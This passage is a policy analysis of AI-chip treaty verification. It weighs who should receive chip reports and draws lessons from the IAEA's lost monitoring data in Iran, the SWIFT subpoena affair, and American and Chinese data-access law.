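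Extra copies also create more opportunities for leaks. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of losing its records and a 1% chance of leaking them, and that these failures are independent. With three holders, the chance that all three lose the records is one in a million, but the chance that at least one leaks them is almost 3%. Encryption reduces the risk of a leak because a holder can store a copy it cannot read.

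### Data receipt in the treaty proposals

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and set up a council, with the United States and China as its first members, and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Governments would collect chip inventories and send them to the CTB, which "serves as the central point for receiving declarations and sharing information". They would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the chips' locations, types, quantities, available serial numbers and connections.

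The draft is less clear about reports from the chips themselves. It lists on-chip mechanisms among the ways to check how owners use their chips, and makes the chips "subject to monitoring by the Parties, coordinated by the CTB". Under that wording, a report could go first to the CTB, the host government or foreign inspectors at the site. A web version of the draft, on the site If Anyone Builds It, calls the inspectorate the ISIA. Its notes put chips that outsiders rent in member countries under "ISIA monitoring", which also does not specify who receives the data first.

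The CTB must give the United States and China everything it "receives or generates", and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. It would therefore serve partly as a conduit between the two governments. This duty does not cover a report that a host government keeps to itself, because the CTB never receives it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that owners register their chips with a "central regulator". They think international inspectors would probably install their own cameras in data centres. They propose using several servers to check chips' locations but do not say who would run them, and they state that "institutional details are not the focus" of their work. Their preference for inspectors' cameras would also be a reason to let inspectors control the servers, since an owner could tamper with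 a server's clock as well as with a camera.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define chip-based reporting as "Automatic notification if chips are used for unauthorized purposes". They do not specify who would receive the notification, and leave the division of power within an international institution to future work. Their closest precedent is a line of NVIDIA graphics cards whose firmware could detect Ethereum mining. This is evidence that firmware can recognise a type of workload, but it does not help decide whom to notify.

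*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives more attention to physical control. It proposes a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, which both sides would guard and monitor. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. The centre would run sensitive checks, such as tests on a secret AI model, and each side might keep the right to wipe the centre's memory without the other's consent. That right would protect secrets, but it would also let a government under suspicion destroy evidence, so the centre would be a poor place for the only copy of compliance data.

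The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees cover powers other than that of receiving the data first. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". Aarne and Petrie suggest an international body with a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. That body could oversee production, or the main member states could do so independently, or both. A treaty that adopted these chips would still have to specify where they send their routine reports.

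### A cluster stops reporting for 72 hours

Suppose a registered cluster of 20,000 chips stops reporting at midnight on Sunday and resumes at midnight on Wednesday, leaving 1.44 million hourly messages missing. The owner blames a damaged network cable.

If each chip can do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the cluster can do 8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. It would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about 35 hours. In the 72 hours before the reports resumed, it could do about twice that much work, which is only 2% of the 2023 US reporting threshold. A lower treaty limit therefore gives the inspectorate less time to react.

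The owner would know about the silence before anyone else in every design. The table shows what would happen next.

| Design | Who else knows first | Who can explain it away | Who can call for an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer first | The manufacturer, within about an hour | The owner to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer to the inspectorate | The inspectorate or another state, once the manufacturer passes on the news |
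| Government first | The host government | The host government, possibly before anyone asks | In practice, only a state with evidence of its own |
| Inspectorate first | The inspectorate | The owner and the host government, without independent records | The inspectorate, if the treaty gives it that right |
| Several copies at once | All the holders together | The owner, subject to a comparison of the copies | Any holder with that right under the treaty |

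Government collection performs worst. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, the next register could be almost 90 days away, and it would list the chips' number and location but not their activity. Because all 20,000 chips would still be at the registered address, the government could file an accurate register that gave no sign they had gone silent.

Several copies would make the owner's explanation easier to test. If the damaged cable affected only the connection to the inspectorate, the host's copy would contain the missing messages, and the host could clear the owner the same day. If every copy had the same gap, the fault would probably lie at the owner's site or in its main connection.

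A running total in each chip's work meter could help show what happened during the silence, though no design would directly show what the chips did. If the owner claimed a power cut, an increase of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations across the cluster would disprove the claim. A claimed network fault would be harder to judge, because the chips could have carried on with permitted work. Wasil and colleagues suggest infrared images and electricity data as outside checks on data centres. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could draw 14 megawatts. An electricity meter should show whether the chips were running, but it would not identify the work.

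Anyone who learned of the silence would still need approval to visit the cluster. Under the MIRI draft, any party may request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. To guarantee that inspectors get inside within 35 hours of the first missed report, the council would have to approve the visit within about 11 hours of that report. If the cluster were in China or the United States, that country could block the visit, because the inspection clause requires consensus even when a council member is under suspicion.

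The draft has two quicker remedies for registered sites. It requires continuous monitoring, so inspectors may already be there, and owners must switch off chips whose use the CTB cannot adequately verify. But each council member can veto the CTB's decisions, so a great power could still protect its own cluster or an ally's.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not demanded challenge inspections when a violator had a great-power patron, and propose triggering inspections automatically when computing activity is unusual. A treaty could, for example, require a visit whenever 5% of a cluster's chips sent no data for 12 hours. This would work only if the inspectorate received the data promptly, which is not guaranteed if a manufacturer or government receives it first.

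Many automatic visits would also be false alarms. If a country had 300 registered clusters and each had one such outage a year, inspectors would have to make 300 visits a year, but the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A better first response would be to automatically demand electricity readings and the chips' running totals. Inspectors could then visit if these did not match the owner's account.

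### The sovereignty objection

Under direct reporting, equipment inside a country would send a foreign body information that the country's own government could not read. Wasil and colleagues warn that hardware-based methods raise concerns about sovereignty, privacy and misuse. Military and intelligence agencies have particular reason to object, because a sudden change in workload could reveal an operation. Scher and colleagues accept that these agencies may not want any monitoring. Their draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, but they acknowledge that other parties may consider this unfair.

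One response is to send less detailed data. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check could reveal only a chip's general location. Similarly, a cluster could report only the total number of operations it performs each day. But 20,000 chips answering users' questions all day might perform as many operations as 20,000 chips training a new model, so the total alone would not reveal a violation.

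Coarse data is more useful if the hardware limits what the owner can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups that are fast enough for answering text questions but too slow for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, so they would need less information about each chip's work.

Governments could also ask for a delay before the inspectorate can examine the data. Harack and colleagues observe that the state under inspection will generally prefer a longer delay and the state checking on it a shorter one. They separate the moment when a state commits to a record from the moment when the other side can examine it. Chips could therefore send an hourly signal that they are still reporting, together with a commitment to the full record, while the details stayed locked for 30 days.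 The inspectorate would notice a 72-hour gap soon after it began, and the host could not rewrite the earlier records during the delay. If the delay applied to the hourly signals as well, a banned training run could finish weeks before anyone outside the country knew of the gap.

Sending the host government a copy at the same time would address the complaint about secrecy more directly. The host could read what left the country, check that the messages contained nothing extra and use its own signed records to contest a false accusation. But a government that planned to cheat would also learn exactly what the inspectorate could see. Companies might object because their government would receive their usage data and might use it to favour a competitor.

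Some sensitive sites have no outside network connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that licences and rule updates for chips at such sites "can be delivered by any channel", which could include a disk. Signed reports could leave the same way, after the host's security staff had examined them. If the disk left only once a week, however, the chips could stop reporting for 72 hours and it might be several days before anyone outside noticed.

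## What happens when the inspected state keeps the recordings?

A state that keeps the recordings can withhold them as leverage. If monitoring later stops, the recordings lose much of their value even if nobody has tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had this problem in Iran. Its cameras filmed Iran's centrifuge workshops for more than 15 months in 2021 and 2022 while Iran held the footage. The IAEA has since concluded that it cannot restore its knowledge of what the workshops made.

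### How the IAEA normally gets its data

Governments keep accounts of the nuclear material in their countries and report them to the IAEA, along with the designs of their nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 127 states had joined its secure web portal for such reports by the end of June 2025. The IAEA compares the accounts with evidence it collects itself, including inspection results, laboratory samples and satellite images.

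The IAEA also installs equipment to cover the time between visits. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Cameras film the places where someone could move material, and unattended monitors measure things such as radiation levels. These devices help give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors say what happened at a site while they were away.

Inspectors can collect the data when they visit, or the equipment can transmit it to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office. Remote transmission saves trips and gives early warning when a device is failing. It also helps when war limits inspectors' access, as it has in Ukraine, where the IAEA says its remote and unattended systems have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge.

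The IAEA had about 55,600 active items of safeguards equipment in June 2025, which had cost it over €259 million. These include laboratory and computer equipment, so there are fewer monitoring devices. According to older figures from the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA had 1,563 cameras and 24,800 seals, and used remote monitoring at 137 of roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2021, it verified about 27,900 seals with a core group of about 275 inspectors, or roughly 100 seals per inspector.

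### Equipment shared with Euratom

In the European Union, the IAEA works alongside Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, which has its own inspectors. Since 1992 the two have planned inspections together and used common instruments, and one inspector often does a job that used to take two. They also developed software together to review data from the equipment. The IAEA approved the software for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

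Sharing equipment saves money, but it can make the evidence less independent. In slides on joint-use equipment, the IAEA notes that some data may be easier to get from a state's or operator's device than from its own, and that this may burden operators less. The IAEA also warns that the data may be hard to authenticate, that the safeguards may be easier to defeat and that outsiders may doubt the agency's independence.

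In Europe, the IAEA shared the work, but it had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. According to a later IAEA account, its director general told the board in June 1992 that he would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks".

A chip inspectorate could use a cluster owner's power meters on similar terms if it received the readings directly and could authenticate them. However, these meters deserve less trust because they belong to the party under inspection, whereas Euratom is itself an inspectorate and answers to many governments.

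### Iran holds the recordings

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the temporary arrangement that followed. The extra cameras, a device that measured uranium enrichment at the Natanz plant, and a flow meter at a heavy water plant would keep running. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. The IAEA hoped to use the data to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

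Iran had custody of the data, and the IAEA had no access to it. Seals would let inspectors detect tampering with the recordings, but could not make Iran hand them over. The IAEA continued its ordinary inspections of the enrichment plants. It was mainly losing the ability to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and Iran's production of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there and showed them to inspectors on 4 September. According to Bloomberg (2021), which had seen the IAEA's report, one camera was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

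An unnamed Iranian official said the attack had also destroyed the storage device, according to Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the disappearance "very strange". Business Recorder reported that Grossi doubted the footage was missing, and that a December deal to reinstall cameras at Karaj did not address the question. The IAEA had no copy of its own to settle the matter.

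Iran let the IAEA install replacement cameras that month, but the IAEA could not be certain whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime. In January 2022 Iran told inspectors it would move production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, from Karaj to Isfahan, according to Sawt Beirut International. The IAEA installed cameras there as well.

By then the IAEA had accepted that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about these parts. It still expected the remaining footage to be useful, because it could compare the footage with whatever Iran eventually declared.

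### The cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. Iran told the IAEA the same day that the extra equipment would have to be removed. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reported that Iran then began removing 27 cameras. On 9 June inspectors took down the cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and at two workshops in Isfahan, and stored the cameras and recordings at those sites under IAEA seals.

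The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the recordings stayed sealed and it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. After that, it would need much stricter measures. Grossi warned that a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the nuclear deal, according to the Arms Control Association.

Iran let the deadline pass. In September Grossi said that even if Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would have to establish whether the stored data was complete and accurate. Even then, he said, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water (The Jewish Press, 2022).

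The IAEA later put some cameras back under a new agreement, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported, but this did not repair the record. After more than four years without the monitoring that the 2015 deal required, the IAEA (2025) wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

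### War widens the gap

Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists damage to the Tehran Research Centre and to a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Inspectors had left cameras and recordings at the Tehran centre in 2022 and had left others in the city of Isfahan, so some of the recordings may no longer exist.

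Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but in September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about this stock as well.

That month the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran terminated the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Between the first attacks and June 2026, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could not give the size or location of the enriched uranium, or the number of centrifuges, in the rest of the country.

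Satellite images were a poor substitute. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

Later that month Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). But Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

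The two sides had not settled the dispute by late November. Iran had declared an enrichment plant the day before the 2025 attacks began, but the IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report described by Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

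### How unread data becomes a bargaining asset

The 2021 arrangement gave Iran something to trade, because the IAEA and Western governments wanted the footage and Iran could offer it without giving up any centrifuges or uranium. Keeping the footage sealed did Iran little harm, while destroying it would have left Iran unable to trade it and looked like an admission of guilt.

Iranian officials openly tied monitoring to the wider dispute. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's nuclear programme, defended removing the Karaj cameras by saying that the other parties to the 2015 deal "did not implement their commitments", according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. The newspaper thought the remark was apparently aimed at a domestic audience, so it is imperfect evidence of Iran's strategy. The timing in June 2022 is stronger evidence, since Iran ordered the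 equipment out on the day of the board's censure.

The footage was worth less once filming stopped, because inspectors needed an unbroken chain from the last reliable count to the present:

centrifuges now = centrifuges at the last count + centrifuges made since − centrifuges scrapped since.

Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 centrifuges in February 2021 and the recordings showed Iran making another 500 by June 2022. If Iran declared 2,500 in 2026, the recordings would support the first 1,500, but inspectors would have only Iran's word for when the other 1,000 were made. They could count all 2,500 and still not know whether Iran had made another 1,500 after June 2022 and hidden them, because even perfectly preserved recordings would not cover that period.

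Bargaining explains only part of what Iran has done, especially since the attacks. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. According to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its sites even if its accounts are honest. Governments might withhold the locations of their data centres for the same reason, whatever confidentiality rules an inspectorate adopted.

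### Were stored recordings better than none?

The best defence of the 2021 arrangement is that without it there would probably have been no recordings. Iran had already stopped honouring the deal and could have switched the equipment off that February. Instead, inspectors kept the devices working for another 15 months. If diplomats had revived the deal in the spring of 2022, the IAEA could have checked most of Iran's declarations for the period against the footage. The recordings may also have discouraged cheating, since Iran could not be sure that inspectors would never see them.

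This is a good argument for the arrangement as an emergency measure. Even after the loss at Karaj, the IAEA thought the data worth having, and it gave Iran a few weeks to save the arrangement after the cameras came down. The arrangement also did not cause the later wars or Iran's refusal to admit inspectors.

The Iran arrangement is a much weaker argument for designing a treaty this way from the start. The recordings would have been useful only if Iran had returned to the deal, which was least likely when relations were worst and the evidence mattered most. Sealed storage also made it easier to put off a decision, because each side could tell itself the data was safe. A treaty that relied on sealed storage at the site would need a date on which the inspectorate could open the seals without asking the host again.

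The lack of shared evidence also made diplomacy harder. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that, without inspectors, governments had to rely on their own intelligence estimates and had "no commonly agreed facts" to negotiate from.

### What would be different with chips

The IAEA's equipment can transmit data, so the footage stayed in Iran because of the terms of the agreement, not for lack of technology. A chip can also sign a report and send it abroad within seconds, but a chip treaty could repeat the mistake if it allowed hosts to store the reports and release them later.

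If the cameras in Iran had transmitted continuously, the IAEA would have had the Karaj footage up to the attack and the other footage up to June 2022, but nothing after that. Immediate reporting therefore preserves what has already been recorded but does not guarantee that recording will continue.

An accident would put much less data at risk with chips. Inspectors in Iran serviced the equipment every three months, so the destruction of a camera might have meant losing weeks of footage. If a chip reported every hour and the inspectorate received each report promptly, a fire in the data centre would destroy at most about an hour of unsent data.

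A host could still cut the network. It might cite a security threat and promise to store the signed reports until the danger passed, which would recreate the 2021 arrangement with Iran. Once the inspectorate received the backlog, it could detect missing or altered reports. But the host would decide when to hand the backlog over, and could bargain over it until then.

A gap in chip data might also be easier to fill than a gap in centrifuge data, because a chip's work meter keeps a running total and a centrifuge workshop has no equivalent. The total would help only if inspectors could find the same chips again and the host had not bypassed the meters. Inspectors would not know about chips that a domestic factory had made in secret during the gap, which is the same problem the IAEA has with centrifuges.

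A gap in monitoring is a bigger problem with AI than it was with centrifuges. The IAEA thought its checks might survive a gap of three to four weeks. In that time, the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform between 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 15 to 19 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A developer could then copy the finished model onto a disk and take it away. The IAEA can also look for traces of undeclared nuclear work in environmental samples, but a training run leaves no comparable residue in the building.

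Unlike a camera, which cannot stop a centrifuge, a chip could be designed to stop working unless it received a new licence every few days. A host that cut the network would then lose its computing power, unless it could bypass the check or get licences some other way. The obstacles to this remedy are as much political as technical, because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. China has already questioned NVIDIA over fears that the H20 allows such control, so it would probably demand a share in any decision to withhold a licence.

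## Which courts and security agencies can reach the data?

A court can order a company to hand over chip data whatever the company has promised its customers, so the custodian's legal home matters as much as its promises. An American company must obey American orders even for records it keeps abroad. A Chinese company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or enforcement agency. An international inspectorate could refuse such orders if a treaty gave it immunity. Immunity is the strongest legal protection available, but it would depend on the country that hosted the servers, and it would not stop an intelligence agency from stealing the data.

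### The SWIFT subpoenas

The closest precedent is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, which carries payment instructions between banks. In 2001 it had data centres in the Netherlands and Virginia. Each held a copy of every message in case the other failed, so a payment from Madrid to Milan left a record in the United States.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The Treasury's sanctions office served administrative subpoenas on SWIFT, according to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, an EU account of the affair. An agency can issue such a subpoena without asking a judge. The Treasury took messages in bulk and later searched its own copy. SWIFT obtained a promise that the searches would concern only terrorism, and its representatives could watch the searches and stop any they thought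 improper.

The public learned of the programme only in June 2006, from the press. The Belgian Privacy Commission published its *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) that September. The commission found SWIFT in "a conflict situation between American and European law" and thought it had made errors of judgement, according to *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups. The commission thought SWIFT should have followed Belgian rules on notification and on transfers outside the EU.

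SWIFT (2006) replied that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory, and that the American authorities had served them on its US branch. SWIFT added in *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission* that private companies can uphold the law but "cannot make policy". The commission largely cleared SWIFT in 2008 after a longer inquiry, but its ruling could not undo the searches of European payment data that the Treasury had been making for years.

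### The 2010 agreement and its overseers

SWIFT solved part of the problem by moving the data. It opened a centre in Switzerland and from the start of 2010 kept messages between European banks on European servers. A subpoena to the US branch no longer produced them, so Washington had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A revised version entered into force on 1 August, as the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) records. It works like this:

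1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request is narrow enough and explains why the data is necessary. SWIFT must comply once Europol approves.
3. The Treasury stores the data, but may search it only for people or groups it already has reason to connect with terrorism.
4. Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, can question searches and block them.
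5. The Treasury must delete data that no search has extracted within five years.

The first joint review found that the Americans had implemented all the relevant parts of the agreement and had sometimes gone further than it required. According to the European Parliament's summary, the reviewers met the overseers, auditors and Treasury officials, and mainly asked for more public information. In 2022 the Commission was still "broadly" satisfied. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission "broadly" satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the Commission credited the programme with more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021, and that it relied on information from the Treasury and Europol.

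Europol's data-protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the Treasury's written requests were too general for Europol to check properly, and that the Treasury had given some of its reasons only orally. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency was also accessing SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission questioned the US government and found no evidence of a breach, but an overseer who sits beside the Treasury's analysts would not see what another agency collected elsewhere.

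A chip inspectorate could copy the overseers, since a person who can block a search as it happens is a stronger safeguard than an annual audit. The more important lesson is that the EU got a binding say only after the data had left American territory, although SWIFT's own safeguards had existed since the early years of the programme.

### What American law can compel

NVIDIA, which now holds much of the world's chip data, could not repeat SWIFT's move by renting servers in Zurich. Section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, added by the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A copy on PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, showed the same wording in April 2026.

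Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, argues that many people have mistaken the act for a new surveillance power. The act clarified that it doesn't matter where the data is stored, but did not change the standards the government must meet to get it. Investigators still need a warrant for the content of messages, for instance, but can get many other records with a lower level of proof. Most chip readings would probably fall into the second group.

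It is uncertain whether section 2713 covers a service like Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA stores and processes customers' data over the internet, which resembles remote computing, but the statute defines remote computing as a service to the public, and NVIDIA admits customers by application. The answer would make little practical difference, because an ordinary subpoena can also reach documents that a company controls abroad, and BIS can demand records under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

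A foreign customer would have few ways to object. Section 2703(h) lets a provider ask an American court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. Daskal counts two such agreements, with Britain and Australia, and describes talks with the EU and Canada as stalled. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, NVIDIA would have to rely on the court's general discretion to respect foreign law.

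DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes the resulting dispute with Europe. Since August 2026, EU authorities have been able to send orders for evidence directly to service providers, including companies outside the EU. American law blocks some disclosures to foreign governments, while Article 48 of the EU's data-protection regulation restricts disclosures to foreign courts. DFRLab concludes that only a political agreement can resolve the conflict. Article 48 would be of limited use to a data-centre owner because it protects only personal data, which rarely includes a chip's temperature or workload.

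Foreign-intelligence law allows more secretive access. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies direct American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other service companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. NVIDIA could well fit that definition. But the agencies select targets by details such as email addresses, so the programme might be poorly suited to collecting readings from thousands of machines.

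Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain binding until they expire. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center (2026), so the authority lasts until March 2027. The Brennan Center also notes that Yahoo refused to comply with an order during a similar lapse in 2008 and lost.

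In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the surveillance law before the new Congress meets. The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. That requirement would not protect a foreign data-centre owner. One pending bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which might matter more to NVIDIA's customers.

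If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. To get one, officials must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service. That requirement is a serious obstacle to watching a private company, but a much smaller one to watching a foreign government's own data centre. Collection outside the United States relies largely on presidential authority, which did not expire in June.

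### What Chinese law forbids

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law does not identify the approving authority (Gibson Dunn, 2021). Fines can reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). A cluster of 20,000 chips might cost several hundred million dollars, so its owner would probably worry more about other possible penalties, such as an order to suspend business.

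The restriction does not apply to China's own authorities. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires them to assist intelligence work. A Chinese chipmaker that collected reports from its customers would therefore be as exposed to data demands from the Chinese government as NVIDIA is to those from the US government.

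China added to the restrictions with two decrees in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) says that Article 13 of Decree 834 limits foreigners' collection of information about supply chains in China. This limit might apply to an inspector who traced chips from a Chinese factory to a data centre. Decree 835, announced on 13 April in Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), lets the authorities forbid compliance with foreign measures they consider improper. Its Article 12 refers to criminal liability for individuals.

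Decree 835 does not name any foreign law, so its effect on chip reporting depends on later decisions. If China's Ministry of Justice declared an American location-check requirement improper, a Chinese data centre could not lawfully comply unless the ministry made an exception. Foreign companies that enforced the requirement could have their assets frozen or be banned from investing, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026).

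A treaty could avoid most of this. Article 36, in the translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. China could therefore approve all the reports the treaty required at once, when it ratified. If each transfer needed separate approval, Beijing could withhold the data whenever relations worsened, much as Iran withheld the IAEA's recordings. The treaty should also state that the decrees do not apply to the inspectorate.

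### Inviolable archives

An international organisation's archives can be immune from national courts. Article II of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, "inviolable wherever located". The IAEA has a similar agreement. A court in a country bound by such an agreement may not order a search of the archives or compel the organisation to produce documents, even if they would help to solve a crime. The organisation itself decides whether to waive its immunity.

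Only states that accept the inspectorate's immunity must respect it, and each applies it through its own law. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects organisations that the president designates, and the president can withdraw the protection. A chip treaty should therefore itself grant the immunity, and every party should write it into domestic law before the first report arrives.

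The protection also may not extend to data held by others. In a 1988 case over the collapse of the International Tin Council, Britain's House of Lords held that a document stopped being part of the council's archives once an authorised official gave it to an outsider. The plan is to send copies of each report to the inspectorate, the host government and an independent operator. A court could order the operator to produce its copy unless the treaty treated the operator as holding it for the inspectorate.

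### Commercial clouds and servers abroad

The wording of the UN convention supports a claim of immunity by an organisation that stores its data on a commercial cloud. "Wherever located" does not exclude a server that belongs to Amazon or Microsoft, and the convention protects UN property "by whomsoever held" from search. But the drafters were thinking of paper, and there is little case law on cloud storage. The more immediate problem is that a court would send its order to the cloud company, which might have to keep it secret. The inspectorate could not then assert its immunity, because it would not know about the order.

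A contract can require the company to tell the inspectorate about an order and to object on its behalf, but it cannot override a lawful ban on disclosure. Encryption is more dependable. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the example of the messaging service Signal, which received a grand jury subpoena in October and could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. A cloud company without the key to the chip reports could likewise hand over only unreadable files, although their size and timing might still reveal something.

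A cloud company can also cut off its customer. The United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported that he then lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The United States has never joined the court, so the immunities in the court's treaty did not protect it there.

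Some governments and organisations protect their servers in another country through a hosting agreement. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats the rooms and the data as inviolable, and its officials need Estonia's permission to enter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which holds records on prisoners and missing people, negotiates its immunities country by country because it is not an intergovernmental body. It has a headquarters agreement with Switzerland and has opened a "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg, where it can develop digital services under similar protection.

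The table applies these rules to one report from the chip in Kuala Lumpur.

| Custodian and place | Who could lawfully compel release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, in the United States | American courts and agencies | The owner may never learn of a secret order |
| NVIDIA, in Switzerland | American authorities, and Swiss ones | Moving the server adds a second legal system without removing the first |
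| A Chinese manufacturer, in China | Chinese authorities | Other parties get nothing without Beijing's approval |
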